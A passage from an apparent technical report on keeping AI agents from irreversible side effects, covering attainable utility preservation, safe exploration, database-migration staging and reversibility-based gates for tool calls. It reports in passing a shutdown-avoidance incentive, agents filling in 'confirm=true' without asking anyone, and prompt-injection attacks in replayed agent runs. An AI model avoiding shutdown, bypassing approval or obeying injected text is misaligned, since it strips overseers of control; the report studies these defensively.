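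In the off-switch test, the agent is about to be shut down and can reach its goal only by disabling the switch. Disabling the switch increases what the agent can do, so a penalty that counts only losses doesn't discourage it. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) does discourage it, because staying on changes the agent's ability to pursue almost every goal. The version of AUP without a simulator failed because it looked only one step ahead and so missed most of the difference between staying on and shutting down.

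Turner and colleagues normally used 30 random auxiliary goals, but five were enough in the crate test. This is some evidence for their assumption that an action which damages one goal tends to damage many others. The table is weaker evidence that goals work better than states, because relative reachability failed with a different baseline and a rule that counted only losses. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five tests with their own design choices.

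The 2020 tests used puzzles in which an agent collects coins and boxes stand in its way. The coins disappear when collected, so the task itself is irreversible. Agents with no penalty, and agents rewarded only for reversibility, pushed every box into an irreversible position, two in the smaller puzzle and three in the larger. An agent that calculated the future-tasks bonus exactly pushed no boxes into such positions in the smaller puzzle, but ran out of memory on the larger one, even with only three boxes. An agent that estimated the bonus with a neural network could handle both, and pushed an average of 0.53 boxes into irreversible positions in the smaller puzzle and 1.04 in the larger.

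### Attainable utility preservation in SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much larger test and noted that relative reachability and AUP needed further research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, where each cell in a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. An agent moves around the grid, creating and destroying cells to earn points. Small disturbances can spread and destroy patterns elsewhere.

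Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried AUP there with a single auxiliary goal. They let the agent act at random for 100,000 steps and trained a neural network to compress the agent's observations into one number. The auxiliary goal was to make that number large, although it had no intended meaning. The agent spent a million steps learning how well it could achieve this goal from different states, then 3.9 million learning its real task with the AUP penalty.

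The task reward ignored green cells, so the researchers used them to measure side effects. They compared where the green cells were at the end of each game with where they would have been without the agent. The table compares the AUP agent with one that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Reward with AUP | Side effects with AUP |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy version | Higher | 28% of the ordinary agent's |
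| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |
| Build patterns among more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns while other cells appear at random | 111% of the ordinary agent's | 39% |

The results are good but uneven, and Turner and colleagues found signs that the results depended on which randomly generated levels the agent received. In a separate set of runs on the easiest task, an agent with the same settings earned 98% of the ordinary agent's reward and caused just over half its side effects. Turner and colleagues also tested agents on the same levels used to train them. Using four or eight auxiliary goals did worse than using one, although more goals should have made the measure more reliable.

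A crude penalty on every cell that differed from the start caused fewer side effects than AUP in two of the tasks where nothing else changed the grid. But it earned less reward, and when other cells appeared at random, that agent wandered about and usually earned nothing. One reason AUP interferes less with ordinary work is that it penalises easily reversible actions only lightly. Turner and colleagues proved that if an agent can get from one state to another and back, with each trip taking at most *k* steps, then its ability to pursue any goal differs between the two states by at most

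(1 − γ^*k*) / (1 − γ),

for goals that pay between 0 and 1 per step. With the discount factor of 0.97 that they used, the most an agent could ever collect is about 33. Moving a crate that it can put back in one step changes this by at most 1, and a ten-step round trip each way by at most 8.8. The proof doesn't work in the other direction. An irreversible action gets a large penalty only if it affects the auxiliary goals that the designer happened to choose.

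### Objections and replies

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) collected the main problems in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*. One is that doing nothing can be dangerous. If an agent driving on a motorway does nothing, the car crashes, so the stepwise baseline contains a crash at every moment. Krakovna and colleagues had noted this in 2018 and added that such an agent would not be penalised for spilling coffee in the car, since the coffee would spill in the crash anyway. They suggested a better default, such as following the road, but somebody has to define one for each kind of task.

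The disagreement is partly about what a baseline should represent. Lindner and colleagues say it should represent a safe policy. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) use it to represent whatever would happen by default, good or bad, so that the agent isn't blamed for harm it didn't cause. The default baseline seems right for a robot crossing a room, but an agent that has taken over driving a car is clearly responsible for the crash that follows if it does nothing.

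Offsetting raises a related difficulty because people sometimes want it. Closing the door on the way to the shop is good offsetting, but putting the vase back on the belt is bad. The inaction baseline encourages both kinds, and the stepwise baseline encourages neither. One proposed fix is to use the inaction baseline and keep rewarding the agent for as long as its task stays done, so that it has no reason to undo the result. Lindner and colleagues object that this reward may also be large enough to make the agent ignore other damage, that many tasks have no definite end, and that an agent still receiving reward after it finishes has a reason to avoid being switched off. They propose tracing which later events are consequences of the task and protecting only those, but could explain how to do this only for tasks with a clear goal state.

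In a chaotic environment, almost any action changes a great deal. If an agent's walk across a field eventually alters the weather, a penalty on all change will either stop it from walking or be too weak to prevent real damage. The problem is worse for a more capable agent because it can predict more of the consequences. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead of two exact futures, since the walk may change tomorrow's weather without making a storm any more likely.

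The measures also ignore whether a change is good or bad, which is probably the most basic limit of the whole approach. Lindner and colleagues imagine an agent that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for each kilogram of waste. It would choose a reaction that produces a little poison over one that produces more oxygen. Raising the penalty's weight eventually shuts down the plant, and lowering it permits more poison. AUP can take value into account if the designer chooses auxiliary goals that people care about, but that means listing what matters, which the method was meant to avoid. A measure of lost options mostly reflects how reversible an effect is, which is a separate question from how much harm it does, as with the clinic's appointment table.

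Finally, the designer has to choose the penalty's weight, λ. Turner and colleagues suggested starting high and lowering it until the agent does its job. In their gridworlds, reaching the goal ended the episode, so the agent could do nothing else afterwards. The scaled penalty for finishing was therefore exactly 1, and the net reward was 1 − λ. With λ above 1, the agent never finished. Lindner and colleagues argue that the range of useful weights may be very narrow, so a designer who lowers the weight in steps could go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that causes harm. They also suggest using a high penalty as a signal for the agent to ask a person.

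### Keeping a way back while learning

Even a good penalty shapes only what an agent has learned by the end of training, so the SafeLife agents could still do serious damage while they were learning. Research on safe exploration tries to prevent such damage during training, and some of it requires that the agent always be able to return to its starting state.

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, observed that most learning methods assumed any mistake could eventually be put right. A robot helicopter that has crashed can't recover on its own. They called a policy δ-safe if, whenever someone stops it, the agent can then follow some return policy that gets it home with probability at least δ:

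P(the agent gets home after being stopped) ≥ δ

At δ = 0.95, the helicopter would have at least a 95% chance of landing safely if someone ended its flight at an unpredictable moment. Deciding whether a policy with this guarantee exists is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel used a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. It keeps the guarantee but may make the agent more cautious than necessary. In simulations on grids of up to 50 by 100 squares, including some of Martian terrain, their agent explored better than ordinary methods did.

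They also showed why three simpler definitions of safety fail. For example, marking individual states or actions as safe isn't enough, because the same action can be part of a safe policy or an unsafe one, depending on what the agent does next and how often.

A safe policy needs a single return plan that works with high probability given what the agent knows, because a way back can exist without the agent knowing how to find it. Suppose an agent goes through a one-way door into a room with two exits. One leads home and the other over a cliff, and the agent doesn't know which is which. A return route exists, but the agent has only an even chance of choosing it.

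Averaging over the possibilities also fails. Suppose a recovery procedure either always works or never works, with equal probability. A planner that uses the average gives each attempt an independent 50% chance of success, so it predicts that recovery will succeed after enough attempts. But there is a 50% chance that no attempt will ever work.

Later work reduced the computation needed. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) describes a method with similar guarantees that starts with a small set of places known to be safe and expands it cautiously. The researchers tested the method on a rover exploring an unknown map.

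As Krakovna and colleagues describe it, *Leave No Trace* (2017), by Eysenbach and colleagues, has the agent learn a second policy, for resetting, which earns reward for reaching states like those the agent started in. The agent doesn't take an action if it would make a successful reset too unlikely. This suits a robot that practises the same task repeatedly, because nobody has to put everything back between attempts. But the method is a constraint with a starting-state baseline, so it would forbid the omelette and could give the agent a reason to stop other people's irreversible changes. Work on learning without outside resets has continued, and *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for it, includes reversibility among the dimensions to measure.

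### Estimating reversibility from the order of events

An agent can also learn from experience which changes are reversible. If its records often show a whole glass followed by a broken one, and never the opposite, breaking a glass is probably irreversible. Grinsztajn and colleagues built a method on this idea in 2021. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) explains that they trained a classifier on the agent's own history to predict whether a change from one state to another was more likely than the reverse. The classifier needed no hand-labelled examples, and the agent could use it to avoid changes that scored as irreversible.

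The estimate is based only on what the agent did, so it can misjudge a change that the agent could have reversed but never did. If the agent opens doors and never closes them, the classifier may label opening a door as irreversible. *Learning to Undo* (2025) lists two other weaknesses. The classifier covers only events within a fixed window of time, so it misses changes that take longer to reverse, and it uses one threshold for every kind of action. The paper instead keeps a running estimate of how reversible each change has proved within a chosen number of steps, and adds an explicit rollback so that a mistake doesn't spoil later learning.

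Other researchers have used similar estimates. The system in *When to Ask for Help* trains a classifier to recognise states the agent can't get out of, where a person's help is useful. According to Lindner and colleagues, Rahaman and colleagues proposed in 2019 that an agent learn an "arrow of time", on the grounds that irreversible actions tend to leave things more disordered. All these methods learn from past events, so an agent has to see some irreversible mistakes, its own or someone else's, before it can recognise them.

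### Reversibility in classical planning

Classical planning doesn't need such experience, because it starts with an exact description of every action. The description lists the action's preconditions, which must be true before an agent can take it, and its effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. An action *a* is reversible in state *s* if some sequence of actions leads from the resulting state back to exactly *s*. A program can search for such a sequence before the agent acts.

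Planning researchers also distinguish between actions that can be reversed in every state and actions that the same sequence of steps always reverses. Suppose a robot can walk directly between any two rooms. "Go from the study to the kitchen" is always reversed by "go from the kitchen to the study". "Go to the kitchen" can be reversed from every room, but the reversal depends on where the robot started, so the robot needs to record its starting room before it leaves.

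Finding a reversal is itself a planning problem and can be as hard as other planning problems. The result also depends on how accurately the actions' effects are described. If the list of effects omits that the kitchen door locks behind the robot, the program will find a return route that the robot can't use.

### Language-model agents

Nearly all of these methods predate agents that send email and run commands, and are hard to apply to them. Computing relative reachability exactly requires a simulator to work out what would have happened otherwise, as well as the distance between every pair of states. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that this was impractical for anything more complex than a gridworld. Nobody can list all the states of a company's computer systems or simulate the people who use them.

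Little work appears to apply these measures of irreversibility to the kind of AI agents this report covers. miclchen's *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?* argues for building an agent's environment so that irreversible actions are impossible or need approval, rather than training the agent to prefer reversible ones.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, do adapt AUP to language models. They keep the shape of its penalty but replace the auxiliary goals with scores from other models. A main model rates how useful each available action would be, and several weaker models, the overseers, rate the same actions for safety. The system picks the action with the highest value of

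usefulness − λ × Σ |overseer *i*'s score for the action − its score for the baseline action|.

The baseline is a cautious option, such as doing nothing. No one has to calculate how well the agent could pursue a set of goals, which would be infeasible for an agent with an email account.

They also adjust the weight automatically. The designer chooses a tolerable rate of violations, α, and after each step the system sets

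new λ = λ + η × (loss − α),

where η controls the size of the adjustments and the loss is 0 if nothing went wrong. With η = 0.1 and α = 0.1, a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.09 and each clean step lowers it by 0.01. It takes nine clean steps to cancel one violation, which holds the long-run rate at about one in ten. Overman and Bayati proved that the average loss ends up at or below the target, if the baseline action is always harmless and the overseers can tell every other action apart from it. This partly answers the objection about choosing the weight, although the system finds the right value by letting some violations happen.

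They tested the method on text adventure games from a benchmark called MACHIAVELLI, which sorts unethical choices into 13 categories, such as deception and stealing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and separate calls to the same model counted the violations in each option. Five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the options for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. These games have no "do nothing" option, so the baseline was the choice with the fewest violations. The results for one game, *Hero of Kendrickstone*, average ten runs of 100 steps:

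| Setting | Avoidable violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

At the loosest target, the agent committed about 40% fewer violations than with no penalty and earned about the same reward. At the strictest target, it earned roughly a quarter less. In a separate test on coding tasks, weaker models that reviewed a stronger model's work also kept the rate of bad changes close to the target.

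None of the five overseers scored reversibility, so the experiment shows that AUP's formula can work with language models, but not that it makes them avoid irreversible actions. The method accepts any score, so a designer could add an overseer that rates how hard each action would be to undo. The automatic weight would still be a poor defence against the worst cases, because it rises only after something has gone wrong. Overman and Bayati say that controlling an average rate isn't well suited to extremely rare catastrophes. An agent that deletes the only copy of a database once in ten thousand steps would be well within a 5% target.

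## Migration practice and side-effect theory applied to the same change

The expand and contract pattern and relative reachability both aim to keep options open, but a small calculation shows that a penalty for lost options doesn't make an agent work in stages.

### Five states of one column

Suppose an agent has to replace the `full_name` column, and the database is always in one of five states:

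- A: only the old column exists.
- B: both columns exist, and the services read the old one.
- C: both columns exist, and the services read the new one.
- D: the old column is gone, but an archive holds a copy.
- E: the archive is gone too.

The agent can move between A and B, or between B and C, in one step. Moving from C to D or from D to E also takes one step. Restoring the column from the archive (D to C) takes ten steps, and the agent cannot get back from E. A direct drop, which replaces the column in a single release and keeps no copy, goes from A to E in one step.

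With a discount factor of 0.9, the reachability of a state *N* steps away is 0.9^*N*. For example, A is twelve steps away from D, so its reachability from D is 0.9^12, or about 0.282.

| From | To A | To B | To C | To D | To E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| C | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| D | 0.282 | 0.314 | 0.349 | 1 | 0.9 |
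| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Nothing else changes in this model, so the stepwise inaction baseline is the previous state. The penalty for a move is the sum of the falls in reachability, divided by the number of states.

| Move | Fall for A | For B | For C | For D | For E | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.038 |
| B to C | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.038 |
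| C to D | 0.528 | 0.586 | 0.651 | 0 | 0 | 0.353 |
| D to E | 0.282 | 0.314 | 0.349 | 1 | 0 | 0.389 |
| A to E directly | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 | 0 | 0.688 |

The total penalty is 0.818 for the four staged moves and 0.688 for the direct drop. Without discounting, the penalty is 0.8 for both routes, because each makes four of the five states unreachable, and on the staged route this all happens in the last move.

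Staging would not have a lower penalty with other numbers. For any state, the falls in its reachability along a route add up to at least the overall fall from start to finish. So if nothing else changes in the meantime, the total penalty for several steps is never lower than the penalty for one step to the same end. Here it is higher because staging first makes some states easier to reach. The reachability of D, for example, rises from 0.729 to 1 before the agent deletes the archive. The measure defined by Krakovna and colleagues gives no credit for that rise but penalizes the whole fall that follows the deletion. If the penalty also applies to gains, as in attainable utility preservation, the gap widens to 0.97 for staging against 0.71 for a single step.

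An agent usually discounts later penalties too, which lowers the staged total to 0.64, but it discounts the reward for finishing in the same way. With a reward *r* for reaching E and a penalty weight β, the direct drop is worth *r* − 0.69β and the staged route is worth 0.73*r* − 0.64β. Staging is therefore never the agent's best choice. The agent drops the column directly if *r* is above about 0.69β and otherwise does nothing.

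The inaction baseline gives the staged route a lower penalty than the direct drop, but only because the staged route drops the column later. It compares every state with A at every step, so over four steps the staged route's penalty is 1.13 and the direct drop's is 2.75. An agent that did nothing for three steps and then dropped the column directly would have a penalty of just 0.69.

The penalty does encourage keeping the archive. If the task counts as finished at D, the agent can stop there with a penalty of 0.43. But suppose we add a move from A straight to D, which archives and drops the column in one release without moving the services over first. The penalty for that move is 0.35, while the penalty for the staged route to D rises to 0.45. The penalty measures which options the agent loses, so it gives the agent a reason to keep a copy but no reason to make the change in stages.

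### What engineers learn between the steps

The essay *Hard to reverse decisions destroy option value* defines the reversibility of a decision as one divided by the cost of going back. By that definition, moving to D has a reversibility of 0.1 and moving to E has a reversibility of 0. But the value of being able to go back also depends on how likely anyone is to need to, and on whether they will discover that need in time.

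Engineers stage changes because evidence arrives between the steps. A comparison of the two columns finds a mismatch, or the accounts team reports that a monthly report has failed. Suppose an unknown consumer of the column exists with probability *p*, and destroying the data it needs would cost *L*. Staging costs *c* in extra work and reveals the consumer in time with probability *q*. The expected costs are then:

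- direct drop: *pL*
- staged drop: *c* + *p*(1 − *q*)*L*

Staging is worth its cost when *pqL* > *c*. With *p* = 0.1, *q* = 0.9, *L* = £100,000 and *c* = £2,000, the direct drop costs £10,000 on average. The staged drop costs £3,000 on average, made up of £2,000 of work and £1,000 of remaining expected loss. Staging would still be worthwhile even if the chance of an unknown consumer were only 2.3%.

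Hiding the column is much less attractive if it reveals little. If the only possible consumer is a yearly job, hiding the column for thirty days has only an 8.2% chance of finding the job. The expected saving is then about £820, which doesn't cover the £2,000. The engineers would have to hide the column for at least 73 days to break even. A penalty on lost options has no term for *q*, so it can't distinguish a useful wait from a pointless one.

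Economists call the value of waiting for such evidence "quasi-option value". The OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of a forest that people can preserve or clear for farming. Waiting and then clearing it is worth 140. Waiting and then preserving it is worth 320 if the forest turns out to be valuable, perhaps for its genetic information, but only 60 if it doesn't. Waiting to find out lets people choose the better use in each case. They would gain nothing from the delay if it couldn't reveal any new information.

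Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, distinguish two ways of learning about an irreversible development. Sometimes people can learn before development starts, as when biologists study the plants in an uncleared forest. In other cases they can learn only by starting to develop, as when an oil company drills exploratory wells, which strengthens the case for doing some development early. Database engineers use both methods. Reading a month of query logs is like studying the plants, and hiding the column is like drilling a well, except that the engineers can restore the column in milliseconds.

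Fisher and Hanemann also agree with an earlier critic that an analyst can't estimate quasi-option value separately and then feed it into a decision. It comes out of a full analysis of what people may learn and what they could then do. This is a problem for any fixed bonus for reversibility, because the right bonus for keeping `full_name` depends on *p*, *q* and *L*, which will be different for the next column.

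Within side-effect theory, the work closest to this reasoning is by Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*. Their agent doesn't know its true goal, and a person reveals it at some random later time. If the person has a fixed chance *h* of doing so at each step, the agent should meanwhile act as if each state *s* paid

(1 − *h*) × (average reward in *s*) + *h* × (average best future reward from *s*),

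where both averages are over the possible goals. If *h* is 0, no correction will ever come and keeping options open is worth nothing. As *h* rises, the agent has more reason to stay where it could pursue many goals, like a taxi driver without a passenger who waits where several likely customers are close by.

Like engineers, Turner and colleagues value open options because of evidence that may arrive later. But they assume that the agent's actions don't affect when the correction comes, so their agent can only wait for it. An engineer can get it sooner by hiding a column and seeing who complains.

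### Where the ideas correspond

Several ideas in one tradition have a close match in the other, though none of the matches is exact.

| Side-effect theory | Migration practice | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The previous version of the database | The previous version goes out of date while people keep working |
| Auxiliary goals | Known consumers | The goals measure what the agent can still do, which may differ from what the consumers can do |
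| Interference with other people's changes | A rollback that erases later writers' work | Engineers sometimes block other programs on purpose |
| Delayed effects | The yearly job | A simulation includes only the jobs that someone knows about |

A backup holds the starting state, but people usually want an undo to bring them closer to the inaction baseline. No backup contains the shop's old product descriptions together with the orders placed since the mistake, because the database was never in that state. A Vitess revert comes closer because it keeps rows added since the migration, as long as they fit the old structure.

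A designer could use auxiliary goals to represent consumers, with one goal for printing correct invoices and another for producing the monthly report. But attainable utility preservation measures how well the agent could pursue each goal. If the agent has access to the archive, it can still look up every name after dropping the column, so its own ability to produce the report hardly changes, even though the program that normally produces it has stopped working. The designer would have to measure how well each goal could be achieved with the consumer's code and permissions.

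Waghmare and Sufi used text files to test the equivalent of interference. After an agent's tool edited a file, another writer changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved file erased the later change every time. A three-way merge, which compares the saved, edited and current versions, removed only the agent's edit. If both edits changed the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. The comparison with interference doesn't hold when engineers deliberately stop other programs. Stripe's old shard rejects requests during a switch, and an F1 server shuts down if it can't renew its lease. Under a penalty on all effects on other programs, both would count as damage.

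Turner's team originally looked for delayed effects by comparing the simulated futures at one chosen step, which misses anything that happens later. Krakovna and colleagues instead compare them at every later step and give step *k* a weight of (1 − γ)γ^*k*. With one step a day and γ at 0.99, a report that fails from day 200 onwards counts 13% as much as one that fails from today. A failure doesn't count at all if the simulation leaves out the report.

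These simulations do favour staging over a plan that destroys data and replaces it later, because they assume that the agent does nothing after its next action. Lindner and colleagues consider this assumption a fault, because an agent that jumps can't plan its landing. For an agent working on a database, it seems a sensible precaution, since the session may crash or run out of time halfway through. Suppose an agent plans to drop a column and recreate it a minute later with corrected values. The simulation stops after the drop, so the penalty covers the full loss. In an expand-and-contract migration, the agent can safely stop at any point before it drops the old column.

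### What each tradition lacks

Migration practice depends on people knowing what they want the database to become. At Google, engineers describe the whole F1 schema in a file. Rae and colleagues report that administrators apply the latest version twice a week, and that an analysis program works out which intermediate states the change needs. An agent told to "clean up the customer table" has no such file, so it must guess what the table should become. If it guesses wrong, it could still make the wrong change in stages that are each safe.

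The practice also relies on cooperation. The engineer who hides a column for thirteen months wants the wait to succeed, and F1's servers either stay within their leases or stop. Expand and contract does not prevent an agent with production credentials from skipping the wait.

Even undoing a change can depend on knowing what state the database is in. Redgate, which makes the migration tool Flyway, warns that its undo scripts assume the whole migration succeeded. If a migration of ten statements fails at the fifth on a database that can't cancel a half-finished schema change, a script that reverses all ten won't help. Redgate suggests keeping the database compatible with every version of the code in production, which is what the stages of expand and contract do.

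Side-effect theory assumes that the target is uncertain, so it addresses the weakness in migration practice. But its exact measures need a list of every possible state. Twenty columns with five states each already have 5^20, or about 95 trillion, combinations, not counting the services, the staff and the customers.

The penalty also depends on which states the designer lists. In the five-state model without discounting, the penalty for deleting the archive is 4/5. If the designer adds 95 unrelated states that stay reachable, it falls to 4/100. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a set of representative states and giving more weight to those people value, with the weights perhaps learned from human feedback. That would help, but the designer would still need to know that the monthly report exists.

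Overman and Bayati avoid the list by having language models score each action. One could ask a model to estimate *p*, *q* and *L* for a proposed drop, though nobody appears to have tested this. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers working on language-model agents have mostly studied risky effects during evaluation, and some have built guards outside the model that restrict its tool calls.

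### Whether databases are a special case

Databases may be a misleading model for other actions because changes to them are unusually easy to reverse. They store exact values, and an engineer can copy a column before changing it, whereas sending an email can't be undone this way. Waghmare and Sufi examined 536 tools that agents can call, of which 203 change something. They labelled 115 of those irreversible and only 31 restorable. These are draft judgements, but they suggest that exact restoration is the exception.

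Database changes are harder to undo than the objection assumes. Waghmare and Sufi put SQLite's general tool for writing data in the irreversible class, because each update is final by the time the tool finishes. In their tests, a rollback command sent afterwards had nothing to cancel. They could restore the old values only because they had saved them first. Much of the reversibility of databases comes from this kind of preparation, and people can prepare for some other actions too.

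The inequality shows how far staging carries over. A trial may itself do some harm, which we can call *t*. Staging then pays when

*pq*(*L* − *t*) > *c*.

| Action | Possible trial | Harm done by the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Drop a column | Hide it first | A late report |
| Email 10,000 customers | Send 100 of the emails first | About 1% of the full harm |
| Pay a new supplier £50,000 | Send £1 and ask whether it arrived | £1 at most |
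| Send a confidential file to an outsider | None | All of it |

A trial of the emails would reveal a mistake that affects every message, such as a wrong price, but would probably miss one that affects a single customer. A trial isn't possible for an email to one person, but the software can hold the email for a few minutes in case the sender notices a wrong address.

The payment is a stronger case for staging. The £1 trial payment saves about £950 on average if there is a 2% chance that the account number is wrong, the trial reveals the error 95% of the time, and a payment to the wrong account would be lost. That saving easily justifies a phone call, even though neither payment is reversible.

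*Revisable by Design* (2026), which presents a theory of how agents can adapt when their instructions change, gives each task a reversibility ratio that is determined by the task's tools and known before the agent starts. But an agent can use the same email tool to send all 10,000 messages at once or to send 100 of them first, so reversibility also depends on the order of the agent's actions.

The objection holds for disclosures. Once one outsider has read a confidential file, its secrecy is lost, so *t* equals *L* and a trial saves nothing. Compensation doesn't restore it either. Waghmare and Sufi let a company move a tool into a less severe class if it documents the reason, but never while the tool's action is still a disclosure. *POLAR* (2026), a system that scores how far an agent's action can be reversed, gives external side effects a score of zero.

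The remaining option is to check the file and the recipient before sending anything. This check does no harm itself, so the original inequality applies, with *q* as the chance that the reviewer notices the mistake. But the reviewer has to foresee the harm, whereas an engineer who hides a column can wait for the forgotten report to fail.

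## Labelling actions by how they can be undone, and stopping the destructive ones

An agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a session, too many for a person to check before they run. A gate is software between the agent and its tools that lets each proposed call run, refuses it, or holds it for a person to approve. One way to choose between these is to label every call by how far someone could undo it.

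### Classifying a call from its name and arguments

A tool call consists of the tool's name and its arguments, the values that the agent fills in. The name alone is often not enough to classify the call. Suppose an agent has a single tool, `run_sql`, that sends any command to the customer database:

```sql
SELECT full_name FROM users WHERE id = 4217;
DELETE FROM users WHERE id = 4217;
SELECT purge_inactive_customers();
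```

The first command reads a name and the second deletes a customer. A gate that checks only the tool's name can't tell them apart, so it either interrupts every lookup or lets deletions through. The third command looks like the first, but it runs a function stored in the database, which might delete thousands of rows. Waghmare and Sufi therefore warn that a command beginning with `SELECT` isn't necessarily a harmless read.

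Their system has a registry that classifies each tool by the worst thing it can do. Rules can then assign a lower class to calls with particular arguments, and the first rule that matches applies. A good rule matches a narrow form that is known to be safe, rather than merely checking that dangerous words are absent. If no rule matches, the tool keeps its original class. The gate treats a tool that isn't in the registry as irreversible.

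| Class | Meaning | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | Reading a customer's name | Run it |
| R1 | The agent can restore the exact earlier state | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Run it, then tell the user |
| R2 | A known later action gives an acceptable result at a limited cost | Booking a room with a small cancellation fee | Ask, or use an agreed budget |
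| R3 | Recovery needs another person or unlimited effort | Removing a colleague's access | Ask every time |
| R4 | Nobody can undo or offset it | Emailing a confidential file to an outsider | Run it only if a person has explicitly authorised it |

In the tested version, the gate asks for approval of actions in classes R2, R3 and R4, and leaves the rest to the agent software's existing permission rules. A company can move some tools down to R1 by saving the old state before each call. The gate then waits for confirmation that the copy exists. If none arrives, it returns the tool to its higher class. The gate doesn't make the copy or check that it is complete.

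### Labels from the makers of tools

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting AI applications to servers that offer tools. A server can attach four hints to each tool, indicating whether it only reads data, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it reaches outside parties (Model Context Protocol, 2026). An application should assume the worst about a tool without hints. It should also distrust hints from an untrusted server, because the server can label a tool as read-only even if it deletes files.

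Waghmare and Sufi converted these hints into their own classes and compared the results with their registry of 536 tools on 20 servers. The two disagreed on 118 of the 481 tools that could be compared, with the hints giving a higher class for 85 and a lower one for 33. Some disagreement was inevitable because no hint can express compensation, so all 13 compensable tools were misclassified. More worryingly, the hints marked ten tools as read-only that the registry classed as irreversible.

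The registry may be wrong too. Waghmare and Sufi drafted it with AI assistance, and Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools. He rated 148 of them. His rating matched the registry's for 75, was higher for 67 and was lower for six. This was a weak check, since he had helped draft the registry and mostly approved an AI's suggestions in batches. At least one of those suggestions wrongly treated a browser's search tool as harmless, although the tool can write its results to a file.

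The sample included all 31 tools that the registry called restorable, and Sufi agreed about only one of them. Errors in R1 matter most because it is the only class that lets an agent change something without a prompt from the gate. Some of the disagreement arose because the definitions were unclear, for example about whether an automatic notification counts as outside observation. Even so, a company could hardly rely on these labels without checking them against its own systems.

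Many tools have no hints. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) checked 98,291 tools on public servers and found no hints on 26% of them, or 47% after leaving out one publisher that supplied almost half the total. Only 3.1% of the tools had a hint marking them as destructive. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) found no hints on 58.8% of a random sample of 2,766 tools. Every server in that sample labelled either all its tools or none, so a missing hint probably reflects the habits of the server's author more than the tool itself.

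Even an accurate label has no effect unless software acts on it. For *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) read the source code of 41 popular open-source applications and toolkits for running agents. By default, 32 of them had no approval step for ordinary MCP calls, and in 39 a destructive hint made no difference. They also estimate that 90% of destructive tools on MCP servers have no confirmation of their own. According to its instructions, one server skips confirmation "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves". Some tools require the argument `confirm=true`, but the model can supply it without asking anyone, and did so every time in live tests with five agent programs.

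Yao and colleagues then paired each destructive tool in their sample with each of 25 applications. In 60.7% of the pairs, the tool would run without enforced approval. If the applications required approval for every tool not labelled safe, this would fall to 5.4%. But for tools that had looked suspicious and were not destructive, the share of pairs requiring approval would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

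### Replaying recorded attacks

Labelling by reversibility should, in principle, reduce these unnecessary questions, because an agent can safely make changes that it can undo. To test this, Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, and counted the calls that different gates would have paused. In 949 of the runs, researchers had attempted prompt injection by hiding malicious instructions in text that the agent would read. Waghmare and Sufi could trace 29 successful attacks to specific actions.

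| Gate | Attack actions paused, of 29 | Approval requests in 1,209 ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|
| Asks about severe actions only | 9 | 1,087 |
| Asks about every write | 18 | 1,895 |
| Reversibility classes, with session tracking | 29 | 1,904 |
| The same, with web pages treated as ordinary reads | 18 | 1,891 |

The full system paused all 29 attack actions, but it required approval slightly more often than the simple rule about writes. It uses session tracking: once an agent has read any data, the gate treats every call that could send information out as irreversible, unless a person has approved the destination in advance. This includes fetching a web page, since an agent can put stolen data in the address it requests. Without session tracking, the gate paused the same number of attack actions as the rule about writes.

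So the test supports watching for leaks, but it doesn't show that sorting writes by reversibility catches more attacks or saves people much work. Saving copies of files before the agent added to them removed only one approval request from the ordinary runs. The recordings came largely from simulated customer service, where changes such as cancelling an order are rarely restorable. A coding agent that mostly edits files might benefit more.

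### Testing the promised undo

To label an action R1 is to claim that some undo for it works. Waghmare and Sufi tested several such undos, including the file and SQLite examples described earlier. They also tested Git, the version-control system most programmers use, which stores each set of changes as a "commit".

| Agent's action | Undo | If nobody else has changed anything | If somebody has |
|---|---|---|---|
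| Edit a file | Restore the saved copy | Exact | Erases the later edit |
| Edit a file | Restore the copy only if the file is unchanged since the agent's edit | Exact | Leaves the file for a person to repair |
| Make a Git commit | Move the branch back by one commit | Exact, except during a merge | Removes the colleague's commit and keeps the agent's |
| Create a table | Drop the table | Exact, apart from an internal table in some cases | Erases the new row |
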